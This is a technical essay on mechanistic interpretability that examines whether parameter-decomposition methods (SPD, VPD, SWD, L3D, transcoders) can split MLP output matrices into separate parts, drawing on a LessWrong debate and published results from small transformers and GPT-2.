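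Bushnaq replied that the features do interfere in the stream, because their random directions aren't at right angles. The commenter answered that linear independence is enough to read each one without error. Bushnaq agreed, but said that training might not find the exact read directions. Learning to read two features separately should get harder as their directions get closer, and it becomes impossible once they coincide. Bushnaq conceded that this difficulty was very unlikely to matter in this network, where the overlaps are about 0.03. The commenter was therefore largely right that the 100 pieces of W_in are unremarkable.

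That doesn't mean W_out should have 100 pieces too. It has only 50 columns, so by the earlier limit at most 50 computations can each have their own output piece under SPD's ablation test. The commenter's objection is stronger for a language model, where W_out usually has more columns than rows, so its shape alone wouldn't justify an undivided result.

The commenter also asked what kind of linear map would not be "global". Bushnaq's example was a matrix that is the sum of the weights of different circuits in superposition. Such a matrix is still one linear map, but on some inputs a researcher can remove some of its parts without changing what the network does.

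### The direct path to the token scores

The commenter's most far-reaching point is that if SPD can't split a matrix without a nonlinearity after it, it will struggle with the output weights of every MLP in a transformer. The commenter's reason is that every W_out, even the first layer's, has a route through the residual stream to the token scores that skips all the later neurons.

Later layers apply nonlinearities to the stream, but they can't remove this route. Suppose a piece of an early W_out writes a small signal that never pushes any later neuron past its threshold. The signal still reaches the unembedding and shifts the scores. Under the ablation test, a piece is unneeded only if removing it does no harm along any route.

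Bushnaq thought the commenter had this backwards and argued that separate read-outs are too noisy. This argument supports the undivided answer for networks without separate read-outs, but leaves open how well SPD would do on a network whose W_out did contain them.

The direct route isn't completely linear, however, because a language model converts its scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. If two tokens are tied and one gains a point, the probabilities move from 50–50 to 73–27, a KL divergence of 0.12. If the same token starts eight points behind, the extra point only raises its probability from 0.03 to 0.09 percent, and the divergence is about 500 times smaller. A decomposition trained to match probabilities can therefore drop a piece of W_out that only affects very unlikely tokens. But most directions in the stream affect the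 scores of thousands of tokens at once, including likely ones, so this tolerance is much less dependable than a ReLU that outputs exactly zero.

### Interference that helps

The commenter also asked whether the evidence for the noise argument came from synthetic or real data, and expected training to make the interference in a real model useful. The toy network can't test that expectation, because the researchers fixed its embedding and unembedding matrices before training, so training couldn't change how the features overlap in the stream.

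Bushnaq disagreed, but didn't want to get into the longer argument and gave no measurements from a trained model. The commenter's question is still fair on this point.

If a model represents "dog" and "leash" along directions with a dot product of 0.2, the read-out for "leash" picks up a false signal of 0.2 whenever the text mentions a dog. That signal slightly improves the model's predictions if leashes often come up after dogs.

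Useful interference of this kind would weaken Bushnaq's prediction that networks avoid separate read-outs because of noise, but it wouldn't help the case for a finer split. The "leash" piece would then do something useful on texts about dogs, so the ablation test should count it as needed there, along with every other piece whose interference helps. The more useful the overlaps are, the more pieces each input needs, and the closer W_out comes to a map that is always in use.

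### Whether mechanisms add up

The dispute about W_out stems from the commenter's first complaint, which was about what the pieces should sum to. In superposition the same weights serve several computations, so the commenter expected the pieces to add up to more than the original matrix. Bushnaq answered that in the circuits-in-superposition framework the circuits' weights sum exactly to the network's weights, and reported being unable to find a general framework in which they don't.

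Stefan Heimersheim is less sure. Heimersheim calls the assumption weight linearity, another name for parameter linearity, and considers it crucial and unusual. For example, a transcoder for a 768-by-3,072 matrix might have 24,576 units, whose weights would add up to a much larger matrix than the original. Heimersheim warns against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison, since transcoders also add their own nonlinearities.

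Weight linearity holds in two of the networks that SPD's developers have decomposed, the toy model of superposition and a hand-written network that approximates curves with straight segments. Heimersheim finds both examples very unsatisfying. Every weight in them belongs to exactly one component, so weight linearity is almost guaranteed, whereas real models probably use each neuron for many purposes. The mathematical constructions for computation in superposition share neurons and still satisfy weight linearity, but Heimersheim knows of no trained network that works like them.

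Heimersheim's earlier example with three mechanisms shows how much more this assumption demands than mechanistic faithfulness. Write θ_ABC for the network's original weights, θ_AB for weights that run A and B without C, and so on. Mechanistic faithfulness only requires all seven settings to exist, while weight linearity also requires them to add up:

θ_ABC = θ_AB + θ_C = θ_A + θ_B + θ_C

The equation must hold for every other way of grouping the three as well.

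A single neuron can satisfy the first requirement and fail the second. Suppose three mechanisms feed the neuron ReLU(x_A + x_B + x_C − 1), and running A alone means keeping the weight on x_A and the bias of −1 while deleting the other two weights. All seven settings exist, but θ_A, θ_B and θ_C each contain the whole bias, so they sum to a neuron with a bias of −3, which stays off on many inputs that turn the original neuron on. The pieces sum to the original neuron if we count the bias once, as a fourth piece that all three mechanisms share.

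Heimersheim's main argument against weight linearity uses the same kind of neuron. If x_B and x_C are zero, the neuron starts to respond when x_A passes 1. If x_B is 0.6 instead, it starts when x_A passes 0.4. So when x_A is 0.8 and x_B is 0.6, the neuron outputs 0.4, but deleting the weight on x_B reduces the output to zero. Removing B changes how the neuron responds to A. No single bias can make up for this, because the right correction depends on the value of x_B. Heimersheim concludes that a network's weights would have to be quite special for its mechanisms to add linearly.

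This is a serious problem for anyone who expects each component to compute its own function regardless of the others. It matters less for SPD's ablation test. On an input where x_B is zero, removing B's weight changes nothing, and where x_B is 0.6, SPD should mark B's piece as needed and keep it. However, more pieces then count as needed together, especially if many inputs are active at once or the inactive ones carry a lot of interference.

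Mechanisms share an undivided W_out just as they share the bias. If A, B and C each have their own piece of W_in but use all of W_out, the weights that run A alone are A's piece and the entire output matrix. Adding up the three single-mechanism networks would count W_out three times, while treating it as one shared component gives the correct sum. To show that this component is really several separate read-outs, critics would need to find a change to W_out that removes one computation's result without affecting the others.

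### Dividing one output matrix with looser rules

A method can split W_out without meeting that requirement if it drops one of SPD's conditions. The alternatives lack the protection against adversarial ablations that Goodfire describes as VPD's aim, and they differ in what else they give up.

Transcoders don't preserve the link to the original weights. They usually replace a whole MLP, but in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained some to replace only W_out in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a 768 × 3,072 matrix of rank 768. They compared the transcoders with their own method, Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), and with a modified VPD. The table's last column shows how much each replacement increases the model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting the next token.

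| Replacement for W_out | Pieces available | Tokens of text used | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWD | 768 | 16,384 | 0.0009 |
| Smaller transcoder | 3,072 | 2.05 million | 0.0005 |
| Larger transcoder | 12,288 | 2.05 million | 0.0010 |
| Modified VPD | 3,072 | 4.19 million | 0.0009 |

The larger transcoder has 12,288 units, 16 times the rank of W_out, and the model predicts almost as well with it as with the original layer. So a much more finely divided layer can easily imitate W_out. But the researcher chooses the number of units, and the smaller transcoder does slightly better with a quarter as many, so these results aren't evidence that W_out has 12,288 parts. Switching off a transcoder unit also doesn't generally correspond to any change in W_out. Goodfire objects more broadly that dictionary methods treat each layer's parameters as a black box, using only the layer's inputs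 and outputs.

Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a compromise called a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT. It replaces an MLP with linear transforms of the residual stream that are each active on only some inputs. A single transform can act on many directions, so a MOLT wouldn't have to split a shared map into one unit per feature. But it is still a new layer that approximates the original, and researchers need a separate method to find the features that its transforms connect.

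Yan and colleagues trained the VPD in the table to match the matrix's output directly. With VPD's original objective, which compares the model's final predictions, they could not get the loss close enough for a fair comparison, even after 1.6 billion tokens. This is a separate reason to doubt VPD as a practical tool for single matrices, although another group might get further with different settings.

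### Sparse Weight Decomposition

SWD stays closer to the original weights than a transcoder does. It approximates W_out by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each of the 768 units between them contributes a rank-one piece, like an SPD subcomponent, but reads from only some of the neurons and writes to only some of the stream's dimensions. In the version shown in the table, the two matrices together have half as many nonzero entries as W_out.

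Yan and colleagues normally set the number of units to the smaller dimension of the matrix, so they don't try to split W_out past its rank. SWD also has no rule for choosing which units to use for each input, so every unit stays in the sum, and the sparsity is in the units' connections. SWD therefore can't supply the matching pieces that the LessWrong commenter wanted, although it can find units that matter for a particular task.

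Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on the task, keep the highest-ranked ones and replace the rest with their average activations. They then measure how strongly the model still prefers correct answers to wrong ones. On a task about code documentation, keeping 3 of the 768 units preserved 96 percent of the original score. On a number-comparison task, it took 256 units to preserve 99 percent. These results come from a version of SWD that uses the weights but no text.

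SWD's circuits also have far fewer connections. In a variant of the test that sets the removed units to zero, a sparser version of SWD kept the full score on the number-comparison task with 12,303 connections, while the smaller transcoder needed 184,320. But this sparser version increases the model's loss by 0.008, about nine times as much as the version in the table does.

Some of the units have recognizable roles. Yan and colleagues looked at six that ranked highly for number comparison, and four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements in unrelated text. In another experiment, they used one unit's read direction to edit the original W_out. On the prompt "The opposite of up is", the edit increased the lead of "down" over "left" by 0.216 points and barely changed the predictions on seven unrelated prompts. They had screened candidate units and prompts beforehand and designed the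 write direction for this purpose, so the experiment shows that a selective edit is possible, but not that the network uses this unit as a separate read-out.

The circuit results also need caution. Preserving the gap between right and wrong answers is much easier than preserving the model's whole output, and the 765 other units may still matter for everything else the model predicts on those prompts. Yan and colleagues also tested only sets of top-ranked units, not arbitrary combinations. As a control, they split W_out exactly along random directions at right angles to each other. On one of the four tasks, this split was competitive in the number of units needed, which weakens the case for reading a small circuit as evidence of natural parts. SWD needed fewer units in most other cases, and its advantage in connections was larger and more consistent.

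SWD also loses the exact sum. With three quarters of the entries removed, the version fitted to the weights alone has an error of 0.366 relative to the size of W_out, while the version fitted to the model's activations has an error of 0.415. Yet under heavy sparsification the second version preserves the model's predictions better, because it uses its limited entries for directions that the model uses. This partly supports the commenter's complaint about the sum, since the approximation closest to the weights isn't always the closest to the behaviour. SPD's developers can reply that their method aims to match both the weights and the behaviour, so it doesn't have to trade one for the other.

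Errors also build up when SWD replaces more of the model. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the loss was 3.90. They had to train the nonzero entries further to lower it to 3.44, and the retrained pieces are no longer a direct factorization of the original weights. They also warn that the units aren't unique and can change with the objective, the data, the starting point and the number of entries allowed.

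One of their measurements is relevant to Heimersheim's shifted threshold. Units of W_out made nearly uncorrelated contributions, apart from a small group, while units of W_in interacted more widely through the GELU that follows them. So if mechanisms don't combine additively, the cause may lie mostly in W_in, even though SPD splits that matrix most readily.

### Splitting gradients instead of weights

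In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), two of whom also worked on SPD, reconstruct gradients instead of weights. For each input, their method, L3D, calculates the gradient that shows how small changes to the weights would move the network's output towards or away from its output on another, randomly chosen input. It then learns a set of directions in weight space, called subnetworks, with the aim of reconstructing each gradient from only a few of them.

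The 5I example shows why gradients can have more parts than the matrix has dimensions. For a linear layer, the gradient on one input is an outer product e xᵀ, where x is the input and e measures how the output should change. If e points along the active feature, the three features give multiples of f₁f₁ᵀ, f₂f₂ᵀ and f₃f₃ᵀ. The features are linearly dependent because they lie in a plane, but these three matrices are linearly independent in the four-dimensional space of 2-by-2 matrices. The matrices don't have to sum to 5I, so the excess that ruled out this split for SPD doesn't matter here.

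As with a transcoder, the researcher sets the number of pieces in L3D. On a toy model that squeezes five features through two dimensions, L3D used five subnetworks, each of which encoded and decoded one feature. The reconstructed gradients had an error of 19 percent, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are on at once. In a second network, each output was a weighted sum of ten features that had passed through five dimensions. L3D found ten subnetworks, one for each feature, with an error of 6.4 percent. The weights recovered from these subnetworks closely matched the true ones, with an r² of 0.92.

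These subnetworks divide the second matrix as well as the first, as the LessWrong commenter wanted. A ReLU follows that matrix in both networks, but the second network's targets are linear and never negative, so its ReLU matters little for the task.

L3D can leave subnetworks unused, as it did with two of the eight it was given for a task with six groups of features. But the results provide little evidence of how large a subnetwork should be. Each group in that task should need a circuit of rank five, yet rank-one subnetworks reconstructed the gradients nearly as well. In a small language model, Chrisman and colleagues split one attention block into 100 subnetworks, a number they describe as fairly arbitrary, and the error was 40 percent. Many of the subnetworks still seemed to have a recognizable function, such as completing a common phrase.

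L3D loses any guarantee about the effect of removing a piece, because a gradient describes small changes near the trained weights and an ablation is a large change. In the five-feature model, moving far enough along a subnetwork's direction switched off its computation. In a deeper network that squares its inputs, switching off a subnetwork was less straightforward. Large steps began to affect the other outputs, although the intended output still changed much more.

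L3D also searches for directions that strongly affect some inputs and barely affect others, so it is poorly suited to finding a map that every input uses. Chrisman and colleagues recognize this problem and ask whether a decomposition should include a circuit that is relevant to every output and serves as "scaffolding" for more specific circuits. If W_out is such scaffolding, L3D could still return a separate direction for each feature that passes through it.

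## Whether MLP output weights in language models act as one map

So far we have mostly assumed that nothing nonlinear follows W_out. In a full language model, this is roughly true only for the last layer. W_out also has a different shape and receives different inputs in a language model than in the toy networks.

### From W_out to the token scores

In the 67-million-parameter transformer, the rescaling step before the unembedding is RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its typical size. RMSNorm also comes before each attention layer and MLP block.

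The following estimates of how much each step after W_out could help a decomposition are reasoned from the architecture, not measured. RMSNorm helps very little. If a piece of W_out adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to a stream of length 28, the stream's length becomes 28.4, so the normalization shrinks everything in it by about 1.5 percent. RMSNorm can't switch off one direction and keep the others, the way a ReLU can switch off a single neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe the steps after W_out as nonlinear but "not very functionally expressive".

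The softmax helps more because, as in the earlier example with two tokens, it hides changes to the scores of very unlikely ones.

The inputs to W_out probably matter most. They are the outputs of a GELU, which returns about −0.05 for an input of −2 and −0.004 for an input of −3. A piece of W_out that reads only from neurons with such negative GELU inputs adds almost nothing to the residual stream. W_out is also wide, so the trace argument doesn't apply and its linear limit is 3,072 pieces.

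If each circuit in the layer turns on its own fixed pattern of neurons, and the patterns are linearly independent, each pattern can have its own read vector. A token that uses ten circuits then needs only ten pieces of W_out. Real patterns are less fixed, because a neuron's response to one circuit depends on what the other circuits feed it. But the example shows that this W_out could split even without a later nonlinearity. The toy network's W_out stayed undivided, but it had too few columns for the patterns to be linearly independent, so we can't use that result to predict what happens here.

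### How many pieces VPD needs

Bushnaq and colleagues published their VPD decomposition of this transformer in May 2026. It covers four attention matrices and two MLP matrices in each of the four layers. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 were alive, here meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. The earlier capacity test used a different cutoff and counted 6,500 to 7,000. On average, 205 subcomponents had a causal importance above zero at each position in the text.

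| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Needed per position | Share of alive ones needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

If a W_out of rank 768 acted as one map, it would need at least 768 rank-one pieces at every position, and four such matrices would need 3,072. The table gives totals for whole layers, but they are low enough to rule out W_out acting as one map in VPD's decomposition. Even if every needed piece belonged to W_out, it would need only 92 in layer 3, or 12 percent of 768, and 19 in layer 1.

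VPD also isn't just listing the active neurons. If a fifth of the 3,072 neurons were active, as in GPT-2, splitting W_out into its columns would take about 614 pieces per position.

These counts go against Bushnaq's expectation that W_out would mostly not be a sum of separate read-outs. They fit the alternative prediction that each token would need only a small fraction of the alive pieces.

The number of alive pieces in each W_out is less clear. For layer 1, Bushnaq and colleagues report 15, 48, 226 and 97 alive pieces in the attention layer's query, key, value and output matrices. These add up to 386, which leaves 462 for the two MLP matrices together. So neither MLP matrix in this layer has more alive pieces than its rank, and W_out has far fewer. The rest of its weights must be in pieces that VPD almost never needs, or in the delta-component.

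One possible reason is that layer 1 does little that the rest of the network uses. A reply in the discussion of the SPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues predicted that few components would activate in such a case. The other possible reason is that VPD decomposed the layer poorly. The pieces of W_in in layer 1 interact unusually strongly at the neurons, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that VPD's result for this layer is "somewhat pathological".

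Layers 0 and 3 probably contain a matrix split past its rank. If neither MLP matrix in these layers had more than 768 alive pieces, the attention matrices would need at least 2,173 in layer 0 and 1,936 in layer 3, compared with 386 in layer 1. The totals don't show whether the extra pieces belong to W_in or W_out. If they belong to W_out, its shape alone could explain them.

The totals also don't suggest that any matrix has more pieces than its larger dimension, 3,072. Layers 1 and 2 each have fewer alive pieces than that in total, and in layers 0 and 3 one matrix would need to hold nearly all of the layer's alive pieces to exceed it. In the main decomposition, VPD couldn't have found more than 3,072 pieces in W_in because it had exactly that many subcomponents available there, though it had 3,584 for W_out.

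### Output pieces with specific roles

Some pieces of W_out have clear and narrow roles. Bushnaq and colleagues found six in layer 2 that activate on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They have little or no activity elsewhere, even on the same characters in other contexts.

They edited one of the six pieces to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". They kept the piece's read direction and replaced its write direction with one that strongly raises the score of the token "o". Changing how the model treats all colons wouldn't have worked, because most colons aren't part of an emoticon.

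For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to a matrix, to make the same change to the same W_out. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on all text where the original piece was not needed. An adapter trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit near the emoticons but larger ones on text in general. An adapter trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit on both measures.

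The manual edit therefore isn't the best way to change this behaviour, but it provides evidence about W_out. A rank-one change affects a token only if the activations there have a component along the change's read direction. The limited side effects suggest that this component is very small outside emoticons, so at least one part of W_out can change without disturbing much else. Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately chose a task with a few dedicated pieces, so the example doesn't show how much of W_out is like this.

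In their second example, the model is given the text "< u , v" and predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. Two pieces of W_out contribute most directly to this prediction, one in layer 3 and one in layer 2. Removing the layer 3 piece from the original model lowers the probability to 0.158, removing the layer 2 piece lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other delimiters, such as a round bracket, which suggests that it still represents the need to close something but no longer the need for an angle bracket.

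Of these examples, the layer 3 piece matters most to the dispute, because no attention layer or neurons come after it. If a matrix could split only with the help of later neurons, this W_out should not have split.

The bracket example also contains the matching input and output pieces that the LessWrong commenter wanted. The layer 3 output piece gets its signal from two pieces of W_in in the same layer, one of which responds to closing delimiters more generally. The layer 2 output piece has its own input piece and feeds both layer 3 input pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues found another such pair in layer 2 while studying how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her". The input piece responds mainly to verbs, and the output piece is active when an object pronoun is likely to follow, among other times.

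Other output pieces are harder to interpret. One piece of W_out in layer 0 helps carry the information that a princess is female. It is active on female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts, many of which are apparently scientific.

An output matrix can contain a small part that has a role in almost everything, alongside many specialized parts. The attention layer's output matrix also writes directly to the stream, and in layer 3 it has a piece that seems to set the typical size of the activations. Removing this piece essentially destroys the bracket prediction. Removing all the other pieces of that matrix that Bushnaq and colleagues had linked to the prediction only lowers its probability from 0.547 to 0.498.

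These short chains also leave out most of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that could predict the bracket and found a set of 14. But this set failed completely when an adversary could choose which of the other pieces to ablate. A search that included the adversary kept 158 pieces. Most of these also seem to deal with closing delimiters, so the mechanism is specialized but involves many more pieces than the two best-known ones.

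*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, used the same model and decomposition. It got better results after switching to training just the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. This is modest evidence that the subcomponents reflect something real, although it isn't specific to W_out.

### What the shorter description loses

A count of 205 pieces is of little use unless they reproduce the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss under several kinds of mask, leaving out the delta-components. For each loss, they also used the original model's training history to find how much of its training compute it had used when it reached that loss.

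| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks between each importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes most of the benefit of training. With only the needed pieces, the model predicts about as well as it did an eighth of the way through training.

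The table also shows that the unneeded pieces still help. Adding them back at random strengths lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84, and adding them back in full lowers it to 2.72. Each piece may matter very little at a given position, but together they lower the loss by 0.22.

There are reasons not to judge VPD too harshly on these figures. The masks cover all 24 matrices at once, so errors from one matrix pass into the next. VPD also isn't trained to do well with only the needed pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues say that training it to do so could easily give a nearly perfect score, but wouldn't show that the pieces captured more of the real computation.

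How much VPD increases the loss is also uncertain. When only the MLP layers were replaced, to compare VPD with transcoders, VPD increased the loss by about 0.32 to 0.42. This is more than the 0.23 increase from masking all 24 matrices, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

An adversary causes much more damage. The divergence from the original predictions rises from 0.83 after 20 steps of the search described earlier to 40 after 320 steps. Complete robustness may be an unreasonable requirement, but harmless noise is unlikely to explain a divergence this large.

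This matters for W_out because cutting the matrix 5I into too many specialized pieces produced the same symptom. The adversarial results cover the whole model, so they don't show that this happened in W_out, but they do mean VPD could have missed a shared part of the matrix.

### How much of the sparsity comes from the penalty

VPD penalizes every piece it marks as needed, so it could mark only a few even in a matrix that the network uses as a whole. For tuning, Bushnaq and colleagues recommend checking that the number of needed pieces is significantly below the matrix's rank, because otherwise the decomposition isn't a useful simplification. A researcher who follows this advice will tend to reject settings that leave W_out undivided, even if the network uses the whole matrix as one map.

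VPD's published settings allow a rough calculation of how strongly it discourages such a result. Training used batches of 64 texts with 512 tokens each, or 32,768 positions. A piece that is fully needed at every position adds 0.0002 to the loss through the basic importance penalty and 0.0015 through the penalty on frequent use. A W_out with 768 such pieces would therefore add about 1.3 to the loss.

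By comparison, the penalties for all 24 matrices totaled only 0.22 at the end of training, and the two reconstruction terms totaled 0.41. VPD would keep one W_out whole only if using fewer pieces raised the reconstruction terms by more than the 1.3 it saved, which is roughly the difference between a loss of 2.71 and a loss of 4.0. So finding fewer than 768 needed pieces is not, by itself, strong evidence against a global map.

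Most of that increase comes from the penalty on frequent use, which SPD didn't have. Without that penalty, the same 768 pieces would add only about 0.15. So the undivided W_out in the toy network and the sparse ones in the language model come from different methods as well as different networks.

The penalty also sets a minimum effect that a piece must have to count as needed. For a piece needed at 1 percent of positions, each use incurs a penalty of about 0.001. On the angle-bracket prompt, removing the layer 3 piece changes the predictions by a KL divergence of at least 0.40, which far exceeds the penalty, so the piece is worth keeping. But if the same piece adds two points to the bracket's score in a text where the bracket has a probability of 1 in 10,000, removing it causes a divergence of only about 0.0001. VPD will then mark it as unneeded, even though W_out still writes the signal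 to the stream.

VPD therefore measures which parts of W_out matter for the network's predictions, not which parts affect the matrix's own output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't normally train it to reproduce the activations inside the network. When they added that goal, the average squared error in those activations under random masks fell only from 0.41 to 0.33. They argue that matching the activations perfectly would mean reproducing noise from superposition that has no effect on the predictions. Leaving out that goal is reasonable for explaining behaviour, but testing W_out more strictly as a linear map would require more pieces.

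Repeated runs also produce different pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with several random seeds and compared each piece with its closest match in another run, using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What they compared | Average similarity to the closest match |
|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| Whole VPD pieces | 0.28 |
| Whole VPD pieces before training | 0.01 |
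| Ordinary per-layer transcoders | 0.81 |

The runs agree far more than chance would predict, but they don't all find the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the same network may have many equally good decompositions. A shared linear map would produce this kind of disagreement, because it can be split in many equally good ways. Ordinary redundancy in the network would too, and the figures don't separate W_out from the other matrices.

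The penalty can't explain everything, because it favors using fewer pieces without requiring one to respond to emoticons or another to distinguish angle brackets from round ones. The effect of removing the bracket pieces from the original model also doesn't depend on VPD's importance scores. These results show that W_out contains some separable read-outs, but the loss figures are consistent with a shared part whose size nobody has measured. A more direct test would reduce the penalties for W_out alone. If its count rose towards 768 and the predictions improved substantially, the current sparsity would mostly result from the settings.

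### Evidence from GPT-2 and larger models

SPD's results on GPT-2 Small look even sparser, but they are much weaker evidence about W_out. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) decomposed the model using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". SPD used 96 subcomponents in total. It had only 768 available per matrix, so it couldn't have split an MLP matrix past its rank.

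In the first layer's MLP, two pieces were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original model made it much less likely to name that athlete's sport, with little effect on the other athlete. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when Christensen and Smith asked for the most famous athlete in golf. They also checked the edits on 100 other factual sentences to make sure they hadn't just fitted the two examples.

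The edits are good evidence that the model stores some facts in narrow directions, but the count of 96 isn't evidence against a global map. The two sentences contain only about 15 tokens, so each matrix receives about 15 different inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, any matrix splits into one piece per input, as it does for independent features, so even a matrix that the network always uses as a whole would look sparse.

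Christensen and Smith also warn that, when SPD has few examples, it can build a new mechanism from weights the examples don't use instead of finding the original one. They often saw it keep extra pieces active in the last layer, which let it leave the other layers nearly empty. A few new rank-one pieces there can write the right answer directly into the residual stream, with no later layer to interfere. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of the layers at a time, so that any new mechanism had to work alongside the original weights.

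VPD has not yet worked as well on larger models as it did on the 67-million-parameter transformer. Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the pieces of that transformer made sense by giving a language model several texts that activate a piece, plus one that doesn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's pieces did about as well as ordinary transcoders. Cao and colleagues applied VPD to GPT-2 Small and two larger models. On the two larger models, VPD's interpretability score stayed close to chance, even when they ignored weak importances in the same way.

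Cao and colleagues improved VPD's scores on all three models by adding a local training signal from inside the network. This also made VPD's pieces noticeably more useful for editing the weights of the larger models, but not those of GPT-2 Small. These results suggest that matching only the final predictions constrains how VPD splits individual matrices too weakly as networks grow. The clearest evidence that W_out has separate, meaningful parts still comes from one four-layer model.
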